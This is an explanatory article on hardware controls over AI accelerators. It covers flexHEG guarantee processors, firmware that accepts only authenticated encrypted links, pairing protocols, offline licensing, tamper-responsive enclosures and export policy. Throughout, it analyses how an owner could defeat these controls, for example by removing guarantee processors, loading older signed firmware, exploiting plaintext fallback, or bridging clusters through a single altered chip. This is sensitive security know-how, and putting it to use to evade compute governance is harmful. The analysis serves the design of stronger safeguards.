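# AI accelerator firmware that accepts only encrypted links, and its role in enforcing external chip controls

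## Why an external control depends on the accelerator's links

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Frontier training takes thousands of these chips and only a few companies can make them, so people who want to enforce rules on AI development have looked for ways to do so through the hardware. Several proposals add a second, smaller processor on the connections that carry the accelerator's data, where it can check or block whatever passes. Such an external control works only if the owner cannot run the accelerator without it. If the accelerator also works over unencrypted connections, the owner can remove the second processor and keep using the accelerator. A possible remedy is firmware, the accelerator's own built-in code, that accepts only encrypted connections to approved devices.

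### Links and firmware

An accelerator does nothing until something outside it supplies instructions and data. These arrive mainly over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's main processor (the "host") and its add-on devices. NVLink, a faster connection that NVIDIA makes for its own chips, joins accelerators directly to one another, and other manufacturers have equivalents. Traffic to the rest of the data centre goes through a separate network interface controller (NIC). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the rates for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator as about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. The newer NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, which exchange data through nine NVLink switches, while NICs connect one rack to the next.

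These rates matter because frontier models do not fit on one chip. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and divided the work among them according to the bandwidth and delay between chips. An accelerator cut off from its peers is nearly useless for a run of that size, and if it is also cut off from its host, it cannot do any useful work.

Firmware is low-level code that runs on small processors inside a device and controls basic functions, such as starting up and managing memory. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them make up a management unit with access to everything on the chip. An owner can freely replace ordinary software, but firmware is harder to change because a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Firmware is therefore a natural place for a rule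 about which links the accelerator may use.

### The flexHEG proposal

One detailed design for an external control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), an idea from David "davidad" Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the August 2024 memo that set out the idea, requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by sophisticated physical tampering, short of permanently disabling the device. It also requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware.

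An interim report followed the same month, and then three reports for ARIA in April 2025: an overview, the technical report by Petrie and Aarne, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on uses between states. By then the design had settled into these parts:

- The guarantee processor is a separate processor, ideally open-source and small enough for outsiders to audit, that monitors the accelerator and checks or enforces the rules. The 2024 documents use the name "secure processor".
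- The interlock is the guarantee processor itself, or a part it controls, sitting on the data path. In the full design it is the only way for data and instructions to enter the accelerator.
- The secure enclosure is a casing around both chips that reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response to it.
- The rules live in the guarantee processor's firmware, which accepts a new version only if enough of the designated parties have signed it.

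An owner could keep a convenient old set of rules by never installing an update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Davidad wanted updates to be possible about every ten minutes so that the same mechanism could be used in an emergency.

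The 2025 reports are also less ambitious than Dalrymple's original vision of a device that would apply agreed rules entirely by itself and report nothing to anyone. The overview judges key parts of this infeasible for early versions, on technical and political grounds. It treats enforcement as one option beside verification, in which the device only produces signed evidence of what the owner has done with it. A bypass matters more under enforcement without inspections, because an accelerator without its guarantee processor is then free of the rules. Under verification, the same accelerator would produce no evidence, and inspectors who know the chip exists could ask why.

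None of these mechanisms is in production. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes, and calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. That rating may be slightly harsh, because a project already under way in 2024 aimed to build demonstration units from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 each, though its builders did not intend them to meet the full security requirements. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also finds that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) has called for a three-year research programme of around $30 million to move them beyond that stage.

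### An example: a limit on cluster size

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), sketches a simple rule that limits how many accelerators can work together, building on an earlier idea from the RAND Corporation. By default, each accelerator may exchange data with others only at very low bandwidth. A user can ask a specific set of devices to form a cluster. The devices' guarantee processors then confirm that they agree on the membership, add up the members' computing capacity, and open the fast links only if the total is below a threshold. Traffic out of the cluster stays slow, but the limit might apply to an average over several days so that users can still load data at the start of a job and collect results at the end. The cluster could also send out backups at high speed, provided that only the same cluster can decrypt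 them.

Such a rule would benefit small users, since clusters under the limit could be exempt from all the more intrusive rules. The threshold is its weak point, because many small clusters joined by slow links can still train models together. Ansari reports that startups already train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The interim report therefore advises setting the limit conservatively.

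Wherever the threshold lies, the rule applies to links. The guarantee processor can enforce it without analyzing what the accelerator is computing, but only if every fast connection runs through the processor.

### What happens when the owner removes the guarantee processor

Suppose the accelerator plugs into a small board that carries the guarantee processor, and that board plugs into the server. The owner could switch the machine off, remove the board and plug the accelerator straight into the server. This would bypass the guarantee processor unless something stopped the accelerator from working without it.

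An ordinary accelerator can keep working after its owner removes the guarantee processor. It is built to work over standard PCIe and NVLink, and the signals at its pins can be the same whether or not a guarantee processor has relayed them. If the cluster limit is 256 accelerators and the owner removes the guarantee processors from 4,096 of them, the owner has a cluster of 4,096, even though the removed processors are still correctly programmed with the limit.

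In the interim flexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues warn that if the guarantee processor is a separate chip, someone could obtain unrestricted accelerators by tampering or by intercepting the accelerators in the supply chain. They call this a major potential downside. A footnote exempts an accelerator that is cryptographically paired with one particular guarantee processor and cannot operate without it. The report lists how to pair separate components securely as an open research question.

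A separate chip still has advantages over hardware built into the accelerator. Outsiders can audit it more easily than a block inside a closed commercial design, it disrupts the accelerator designers' work less, and it can serve several kinds of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in guarantee hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, from when the manufacturer starts work. Parts that a third party adds to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may find them easier to decouple from the accelerator.

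Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outside developers to turn into an interlock, partly because data-centre operators can already swap one maker's NIC for another's. But this also means an owner can swap the interlock out. A NIC also carries only the traffic between servers or racks, not the much faster NVLink traffic inside a rack, so a NIC-based interlock would have to monitor the NVLink traffic indirectly, for instance by reading the accelerator's memory.

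FlexHEG's own protection against removal is its enclosure, which is meant to leave evidence if someone opens it or permanently disable the chip. The enclosure does not protect an accelerator that someone diverts before it is enclosed.

### Three separate jobs

It is easy to say that the guarantee processor "enforces" a rule and to miss that enforcement takes three different things.

The guarantee processor decides whether to allow a workload. In the cluster example, it does this by counting the members and adding up their capacity. If it wrongly allows a workload, forbidden work runs on hardware that is functioning as designed.

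The traffic also has to stay on the guarded path, which depends on where the wires run and what protects them. One attack Petrie and Aarne expect is secretly adding bridge devices that join supposedly separate clusters. The guarantee processor would still be in place and its decisions would still be correct, but some of the data would bypass it.

Finally, the accelerator has to refuse to run outside that path. The guarantee processor can't enforce this once the owner has removed it, however well designed it is, so the refusal has to come from the accelerator or something physically bound to it.

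The third job partly conflicts with one advantage of the interlock. Petrie and Aarne count it as a benefit that an interlock's builder can treat the accelerator as a black box, without knowing much about its inner workings or relying on them. That is true while the interlock is in place, but if the owner can remove it, somebody has to trust the accelerator at least to stop working once the interlock is gone.

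### Why encryption alone does not control anything

Anyone with access to a plaintext link can read or change the data on it, and the receiving device can't check where the data came from. Encryption ensures that only someone with the right key can read the data. Authentication lets the receiver verify who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Common methods such as AES-GCM, which some accelerators already support in hardware, encrypt the data and let the receiver check that it came from a holder of the shared key. Tying that key to a particular device takes a further step, usually involving a public key that the other side has reason to trust.

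FlexHEG uses these tools between guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure in which each guarantee processor starts with a declared map of which devices will exchange data. It gets its intended partners' public keys from a stored table or from an outside authority that approves the connection. It then generates a random session key and sends it to those partners, encrypted so that only they can recover it. Without the key, other devices cannot read the traffic.

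This keeps outsiders away from an approved cluster's data. It does not stop the owner in the example above, whose 4,096 stripped accelerators can exchange plaintext among themselves without joining an approved cluster. The design encrypts data that leaves the enclosure, but the owner takes over the short connection inside it, between the accelerator and its interlock.

An accelerator that accepts only encrypted traffic can still be given forbidden work. Its owner can build a server that supports the encryption, agree on a key with the accelerator, and send it any workload, because encryption only controls who can read the traffic. A useful encrypted-only rule must therefore require the accelerator to work only over encrypted links to peers that it has authenticated as approved. The rule has to cover the host connection as well as the links between accelerators, since a single open PCIe port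 is enough to send a chip forbidden work.

### The question of the real enforcement point

An accelerator that follows such a rule has to check its peers somewhere, most obviously in its firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a partial precedent, a design in which a firmware update disables an AI chip that lacks a current licence from a regulator. If the accelerator's firmware does the checking, however, it may be the real enforcement point. Even if the guarantee processor is open, audited and controlled by several governments, its decisions would bind the owner only as long as the accelerator's firmware enforces them. Anyone who could replace that firmware could lift every rule at once. The firmware is also usually proprietary code that only the manufacturer can sign, so the control would rest on the part of the system that outsiders find hardest to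 inspect.

There are four main approaches to where the refusal should come from and whether a scheme needs it at all. The first relies on the firmware, using secure boot and related protections to keep the owner from changing it. The second relies on the secure enclosure, so that nobody can reach the bare accelerator without leaving traces or destroying it. The third builds the refusal into the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small circuits that each block some essential operation unless they have a valid licence. The fourth accepts that a determined owner may get round any device and relies on outside measurement and inspection to detect this. It is close to Ansari's view that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible.

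## The case for making accelerator firmware refuse plaintext links

The case for relying on firmware starts from the interim flexHEG report's exception for an accelerator that is paired with a particular guarantee processor and cannot operate without it. Some part of the accelerator has to check for that processor. Firmware could do this on current accelerators because it controls start-up and the manufacturer can still change it after the chip leaves the factory.

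The claim that firmware would then be the real enforcement point is an inference from a footnote by Petrie and colleagues, who do not make the claim themselves. It applies only to designs that leave the pairing check to firmware.

### What pairing requires

Pairing can work through a challenge. The guarantee processor holds a private key that never leaves it, and the accelerator stores the matching public key. At start-up, the accelerator generates a random number and sends it to the guarantee processor, which signs it and sends it back. The accelerator checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't pass the check by replaying an old answer.

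The challenge alone is not enough, because an owner could leave the guarantee processor connected until it had answered, then switch the link to an ordinary server and continue in plaintext. To prevent this, the two devices have to agree on a secret session key during the exchange and use it to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. The server does not have the key, so the accelerator rejects its commands. For accelerators that cannot encrypt all their traffic, Petrie and colleagues mention repeating the challenge at random moments. This is less demanding on the hardware, but they expect it to be more complex and more open to unexpected attacks.

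Designers could also tie each accelerator to a single guarantee processor. This would limit the damage from a stolen key to one accelerator, but it would make repairs awkward. If a guarantee processor failed, its accelerator would be useless until someone paired it with a new one, and an attacker could try to abuse the re-pairing procedure. Hardware failures can be frequent. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Petrie and Aarne quote Meta's finding that confirmed hardware issues caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

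Alternatively, accelerators could accept any guarantee processor with a certificate from an agreed authority, so spare parts would work immediately. However, an owner who extracted the key from one certified guarantee processor could build imitations of it for every accelerator in the building. These would work until the authority revoked the certificate and the revocation reached the accelerators.

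Petrie and Aarne also consider a blunter form of pairing, in which the manufacturer encrypts something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware, using a key that only an intact enclosure can reproduce. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, because obtaining the decrypted firmware once would be enough to unlock all the adversary's devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

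### The encrypted-only rule as a sequence

The sequence below is a reconstruction that combines the start-up checks of existing accelerators with the key exchange Petrie and Aarne describe between guarantee processors. It also extends that exchange to the short connection between an accelerator and its own guarantee processor.

```
on power-up or any reset:
    check the firmware's signature; stop if it is invalid
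    hold every data link closed

    for each data link:
        if the peer proves that it is approved,
        and the peer accepts this accelerator's own proof:
            agree on new session keys
            load the keys into the link's encryption hardware
            open the link for encrypted traffic only

while running:
    if a link loses its keys, fails an integrity check or restarts:
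        close it, erase its keys and authenticate again
```

A closed link must stay electrically active because the two devices authenticate each other over it. It must carry only the authentication messages, with no commands or memory access. The code that handles these messages must therefore cope with any device an attacker plugs in, and a bug in that code could let the attacker bypass the rule before any authentication.

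The accelerator and the guarantee processor must authenticate each other. The accelerator must verify that it has reached an approved guarantee processor, and the guarantee processor must verify that it is giving session keys to a genuine accelerator, not an imitation that passes them to the owner.

If accelerators exchange data directly rather than through their guarantee processors, a guarantee processor would have to verify the other accelerators and supply the keys. Petrie and Aarne's protocol gives each sender one session key that all its recipients share, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But a single compromised recipient can then read or forge the traffic of every sender whose key it holds.

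Manufacturers publish little about the security features of AI chips, so the following assignment of steps to components is only plausible.

| Step | Component that could perform it |
|---|---|
| Check the firmware's signature | The root of trust, meaning the hardware and fixed code that every later check relies on |
| Hold the links closed | Management cores on the chip, before they accept anything from the host |
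| Authenticate the peer and agree on keys | A security core, or the GPU System Processor |
| Encrypt and decrypt traffic | Dedicated circuits on each link, which firmware configures |
| Close a link after a failure | The link's own controller, under the management cores |

NVIDIA's H100 already has some of the protections that an encrypted-only rule would need. In one version of the chip, a security device authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start, according to a product brief quoted in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. According to Petrie and Aarne, the security code on NVIDIA's small cores also appears to be formally verified, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that it matches its specification. Such a proof would help with the encrypted-only rule only if the specification included the rule.

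### What the rule has to cover

Accelerators have links other than the obvious ones, PCIe and NVLink. NVIDIA lets third-party devices read an accelerator's memory directly, without going through the host's main processor. A server's management module, which handles jobs such as power monitoring, can also plug in over PCIe, and Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to give it the same access. They suggest these routes as ways for a guarantee processor to observe the accelerator, but an owner could also use them to take data out. An encouraging precedent is NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine and, as currently implemented, blocks direct memory access by third-party devices.

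Some network switches combine data from several accelerators in transit, which they cannot do while the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such a switch would have to become a flexHEG device so that it could decrypt the data, do the computation and encrypt the result. Firmware that accepts only encrypted links would have to treat the switch as another peer that needs approval.

The rule also has to hold when a link is not in its normal working state, including during link training, when two devices first connect and negotiate settings such as speed. Equipment often falls back to a simpler mode if the other side lacks a feature. If the accelerator falls back to plaintext whenever its peer reports that it cannot encrypt, the owner can bypass the rule by connecting a peer that reports this.

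Error recovery creates a similar opening in the middle of a job. Hardware faults are common in large clusters and an idle cluster is expensive, so engineers will be tempted to let a link resume without authenticating again. Some resets may also clear the session keys and the record that the rule was active while the rest of the chip keeps running, so the accelerator has to come out of every kind of reset with its links closed.

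The firmware must not have a setting that restores plaintext links. Manufacturers want diagnostic modes for testing and repair, and some customers would rather turn encryption off to avoid its overhead. Such a setting does little harm when encryption exists to protect the customer, who has no reason to defeat it. But an encrypted-only rule is meant to restrain the customer, who could use the setting to evade it.

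### Why one exception undoes the rule

If the firmware requires encryption on NVLink but accepts plaintext over PCIe, the owner can still give the accelerator any command through the host. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the accelerators can also still work together, because data can travel between them through the host's processor. On an H100, the PCIe connection carries about a seventh as much data as NVLink, so training would probably be slower. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe as a further deterrent, but even then the owner could use the accelerators without a guarantee processor.

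If the firmware instead protects PCIe but leaves NVLink open, commands still pass through the guarantee processor, so the owner cannot use the accelerator freely. But accelerators in supposedly separate clusters can exchange data without going through any guarantee processor, which defeats the limit on cluster size.

The exception could matter even if it applied to only a few accelerators. In data-parallel training, each group of accelerators works through different data, and the groups then average their proposed changes to the model, called gradients. Only the averages have to pass between groups. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could smuggle these averages between otherwise intact clusters, joining them together.

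By a rough calculation, one plaintext PCIe link might be enough for separate groups of accelerators to train a large model together. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of gradients is 810 gigabytes. A link that moves 128 gigabytes a second could send one set and receive another in about 13 seconds. That would be a serious delay if the groups had to exchange gradients every few seconds, but a minor one if they did so every ten minutes.

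Making each chip harder to tamper with strengthens most hardware controls, because a violator has to alter every chip. It strengthens a cluster limit much less if a few altered chips can serve thousands of unaltered ones.

### An eight-accelerator server

Suppose a server has eight accelerators, each with its own guarantee processor on all its links. To keep the numbers small, the agreed rule in this example allows at most four accelerators to work together, and the owner wants to use all eight for one training run.

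| Guarantee processors | Encrypted-only rule in firmware | What the owner can use |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Active | Two separate clusters of four |
| Removed | Active | Nothing |
| Removed | Disabled | All eight together, with no limit |

Once the full system is in place, the guarantee processors agree on which accelerators belong to each cluster and refuse to open fast links among all eight accelerators, which still work in configurations the rule allows.

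In the second case, the owner removes the guarantee processors and plugs the accelerators straight into the server. The accelerators' firmware is unaltered, so it passes the signature check. It then sends a challenge over each link and gets no valid answer. The links stay closed, which leaves the owner with eight idle accelerators instead of two working clusters.

In the third case, the owner has also disabled the firmware rule. The accelerators accept plaintext from the server and from one another, so all eight can train one model together.

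Without an encrypted-only rule, removing the guarantee processors would lead directly to this third outcome. Because of the rule, the owner must also defeat the accelerator's firmware.

How much protection a rule against plaintext links adds depends on whether the owner must attack each chip separately. Physically attacking eight chips takes about eight times the work of attacking one. But if the owner finds a validly signed firmware file that lacks the rule, such as an older version the chips still accept, the same file works on any number of them.

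The owner might also attack only part of the server. Suppose the owner leaves the guarantee processors in place but disables the rule against plaintext links on one accelerator in each of the two four-accelerator clusters, then runs a cable between spare ports on those two accelerators. Both still have valid session keys for their own clusters, so they can pass gradients from one cluster to the other. The other six accelerators and all eight guarantee processors would still work as designed.

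### Firmware-based precedents

Offline licensing is the closest precedent for firmware that keeps a chip idle until it receives proof of permission. The idea appeared in two think-tank reports in January 2024, and Petrie worked out a minimal version that April. A licence is a small file that identifies one chip, sets its allowance of clock cycles, and includes a serial number and a regulator's signature. After secure boot, the chip checks for a licence that has a valid signature, matches its own identity and has a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the serial number, then starts work and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it gets another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

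A licence limits how long a chip may work, whereas the encrypted-only rule limits which devices it may work with. A licensed chip with no guarantee processor could run any workload until its allowance ran out. Both designs depend on the firmware staying intact. Petrie stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. Anyone who got altered firmware onto the chip could substitute another key or delete the licence check.

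The design also needs somewhere safe to record used licences. Petrie suggests spare one-time fuses on the chip, but thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If each weekly licence used one fuse, a hundred would last about two years. Alternatively, the chip could generate a fresh random request at each start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. This exchange is nearly the same as the pairing challenge, with the regulator in place of the guarantee processor.

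Petrie has since moved away from relying on firmware alone. In the 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches, Petrie still treats firmware as the fastest route but warns that sophisticated physical attacks could target its single points of failure. The newer design therefore spreads the check across thousands of circuits in the silicon. This change is broadly consistent with the 2024 paper, which described firmware as a first step, with a hardware version to follow in two to four years.

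Progress towards products has been slow. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering, which counts how much computation a chip has done, the same as flexHEG, and cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. The H100 has usable counters, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because they are accessible through firmware.

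The "fixed set" proposal comes closer to an encrypted-only rule because it restricts links. Gabriel Kulp and others proposed it in a RAND working paper of January 2024, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, and it is the idea behind the cluster-size limit in the interim flexHEG report. The manufacturer or an integrator would group chips into a pod and authorize each to communicate at high speed only with the others. Communication with anything outside the pod would be very slow. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips would check for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any.

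A permanently fixed membership is hard to maintain when hardware often fails, and O'Gara and colleagues list replacing broken chips securely as an open problem. Their alternative is to cap how many partners each chip may have and let only a trusted party, such as a regulator, change the cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of others before exchanging data with them.

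O'Gara and colleagues also explain why the accelerator's own links are a good place for such a limit. A server's main processor can detect its local connections but may not have the layout of the whole cluster, and network cards and switches have information only about the devices next to them. Management software has more information, but an owner might tamper with it cheaply. If every high-performance chip encrypted all its outgoing traffic, whoever supplied the decryption keys could limit how many chips worked together and would not need to map the network. This supports putting encryption on the accelerator, but it does not show that the accelerator's firmware can resist tampering by its owner.

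The third precedent is a plan for introducing such controls in stages. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed putting a security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends starting with firmware updates that add a basic licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, which could be enough where inspectors have access, and the generations after that would aim to resist it. The plan uses firmware where the security demands are lowest, because commercial security features are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

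CNAS (2024) returned to the subject in December, citing the security module in Apple's phones and laptops, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, as proof that a restrictive mechanism can also serve the customer. The comparison with accelerators is weaker than it looks, because the owner of a controlled accelerator may not benefit from the restriction the way a phone's owner usually does.

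Policy proposals still include these ideas. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and offline licensing among the mechanisms that could earn a chip a security certification, and proposes wider export controls for chips without one. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives export certificates, periodic location checks and software-based authentication as examples of such mechanisms. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise concentrates on verification that governments could introduce in about a year. Near-term policy seems to favour locating chips over stopping them from working.

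### The argument from speed

The best practical argument for firmware is that it could be ready years before new silicon. The published estimates of timing measure different things, so they are only loosely comparable.

| What would be deployed | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A licence check in firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version, and deployment within 12 at best | Petrie |
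| FlexHEG through a firmware update or added parts | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | Petrie and Aarne |
| A hardened security module on the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development | CNAS |
| Wide deployment of on-chip mechanisms | A further 4 years after development | Ansari, citing the CNAS authors |
| Guarantee hardware built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development | Petrie and Aarne |

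Petrie and Aarne reach the last figure by adding two periods. The first is the time manufacturers would need to add the hardware to all leading designs, which they guess is one to four years. The second is how long an old generation remains useful for frontier work after a new one launches, which an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggests is 2.7 to 3.9 years. The second period is short because the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in use at launch would supply about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and about a twenty-fifth after 3.9. If growth slowed, they would stay useful for longer.

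Adding four years for deployment to the CNAS development estimate gives 5.5 to 8 years, so both calculations allow for a wait of about eight years. Some of the work may go faster now that companies are building such hardware. For this reason, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentator's post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, cuts about a year from the CNAS timelines, though with low confidence. The post also estimates that the firmware stage would take months, but without strong security guarantees.

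Unlike added parts, firmware runs on the accelerator itself, where Petrie and Aarne expect signals to be harder to tamper with than on a separate board. It can also be installed on chips that customers already own, which a hardware redesign can't change.

However, the speed estimates apply better to offline licensing than to the encrypted-only rule. A licence check needs only secure boot, protection against installing older firmware and a small amount of secure memory, and public documents suggest that the H100 has most of these features. An encrypted-only rule also needs encryption hardware on every fast link. The H100 has it for PCIe, but O'Gara and colleagues expect NVLink to need additional circuits. On a chip without them, the firmware could either disable NVLink, which would cripple large training runs, or exempt it, which would defeat the cluster limit. The random challenges described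 above are a possible compromise but provide weaker security.

The rule also depends on having guarantee processors for accelerators to connect to. Firmware that required one today would disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, not including the work of fitting it into a network card or an accelerator. A manufacturer could prepare the firmware now, but could not switch the rule on until the other parts were ready.

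The manufacturer still has to sign the firmware, willingly or under legal compulsion. Petrie and Aarne note that other companies make some of the components around an accelerator and could update those without the accelerator's main designer. That would help with a network card, but the refusal to work without a guarantee processor has to be in the accelerator's own firmware. CNAS proposes offering manufacturers market access as an incentive. For instance, the US Commerce Department would promise not to extend export controls to new countries if chip designers added an agreed set of security features.

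Owners of existing chips have to install the update as well. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future chip purchases, and asking for a signed report from each chip as proof. These incentives would work on a company that expects to keep buying from the manufacturer, but would do little about smuggled chips, because their owners have no warranty.

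A firmware rule would therefore be most useful on accelerators that ship after the firmware is ready and before redesigned silicon replaces them. Exports make this period important. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the US decision to sell NVIDIA's H200, a close relative of the H100, to China will help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. If a government wanted such chips to carry an encrypted-only rule, the manufacturer would have to install it before shipping, because afterwards the buyer would decide whether to update the firmware.

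## The case for relying on enclosures, silicon or outside measurement

An accelerator that ships with the right firmware may spend years in a building where the owner can open the server, attach probes and experiment on spare chips. People who doubt that firmware can withstand such an owner have proposed three other places for the control: a sealed casing around the accelerator, the chip's silicon, and the cables leading out of the building.

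### A sealed casing around a black box

In the full flexHEG design, one secure enclosure holds the accelerator, all its memory and the guarantee processor. This supports Petrie and Aarne's black-box argument for the interlock, because whatever happens inside the chip, its inputs and outputs pass through a device that outsiders can audit. The interlock's builder also needs less confidential information from the accelerator's designer and can adapt the interlock to a new accelerator sooner.

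The same reasoning applies to the accelerator's firmware. If an owner loaded altered firmware onto an enclosed accelerator, the chip might accept plaintext, but the owner would have no plaintext link to plug into. Firmware that accepts only encrypted links would therefore add little while the enclosure stayed shut.

The drawback is that the interlock must keep up with the traffic on the path it guards. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, more than three times the rate of NVLink and over 20 times that of PCIe. The closer the interlock sits to the chip, the more data it must handle. A faster generation of accelerators may also need a new interlock. Petrie and Aarne would ideally let the guarantee processor access a simple buffer on the data path and control the encryption hardware, while the surrounding component handles the rest of the high-speed work.

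Security then depends on a tamper-evident casing, which shows inspectors that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing from the monitoring of nuclear materials, which relies on special seals and round-the-clock cameras. Most data centres already have the cameras, and the casing probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that the adapted methods could be in use within one to three years. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would struggle to defeat thousands of seals in one data centre unnoticed.

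Evidence of tampering deters only an owner who fears discovery. Petrie and Aarne call this owner a covert adversary and give Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat emissions tests, as an example from industry. Seals and cameras do not deter an overt adversary, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty.

A tamper-responsive casing is meant to stop the overt adversary as well. In one version, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit measures its electrical properties, which change if a drill or probe cuts the conductor. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running if the owner cuts the power. Several independent sensors can each trigger the response, so disabling one doesn't defeat the system.

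Designers can also fill the casing with radio waves and measure how the signal changes when an object enters. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure and practise on it. The original 2022 proposal had assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal.

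The enclosure can also supply a secret key, as in one form of pairing described earlier. A circuit measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure and derives the key from them, so damage to the enclosure would change the key. This design, called a physically unclonable function, needs no battery, but reading the key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. An attacker might also intercept the key as it passes through wires and registers during each reading.

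### What happens when the sensors detect tampering

If the aim is to protect secrets, the enclosure only has to erase them. Enforcement requires more, because an accelerator with its memory wiped can still do arithmetic for anyone who reloads it. Petrie and Aarne therefore list ways to disable the chip permanently:

- Large capacitors charge up during normal operation and, on an alarm, discharge into the chip at a voltage that destroys critical circuits. This requires no change to the accelerator's silicon, so it could suit existing designs.
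- Antifuses are one-time switches that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while they are in the right pattern. The alarm would then change the pattern. This is highly effective but has to be part of the chip from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat very quickly, could sit on the chip's surface until a small electrical pulse ignited it. This is the most experimental of the options.

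For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift alternative that erases the memory the system needs to start. They would keep the alarm and the response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. A false alarm would still destroy a working accelerator, so the sensors have to be very reliable despite the heat, vibration and maintenance staff in the building.

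Heat makes the casing difficult to build. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through a barrier meant to keep intruders out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

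The size of the enclosure is another trade-off. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around a single chip, but an attacker who opens it gets many accelerators at once. A rack is also more likely to contain a part that needs repair, and every authorized opening weakens the protection. To avoid some of these openings, the designer could include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place. This would be easier in an NVL72 rack, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failure disrupts the routing.

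Secure enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS-140, the US standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers can probably compromise the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

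TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, is more confident. A recruitment notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong says its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips". The notice is weak evidence for this claim, but it shows that someone is trying to turn the idea into a product.

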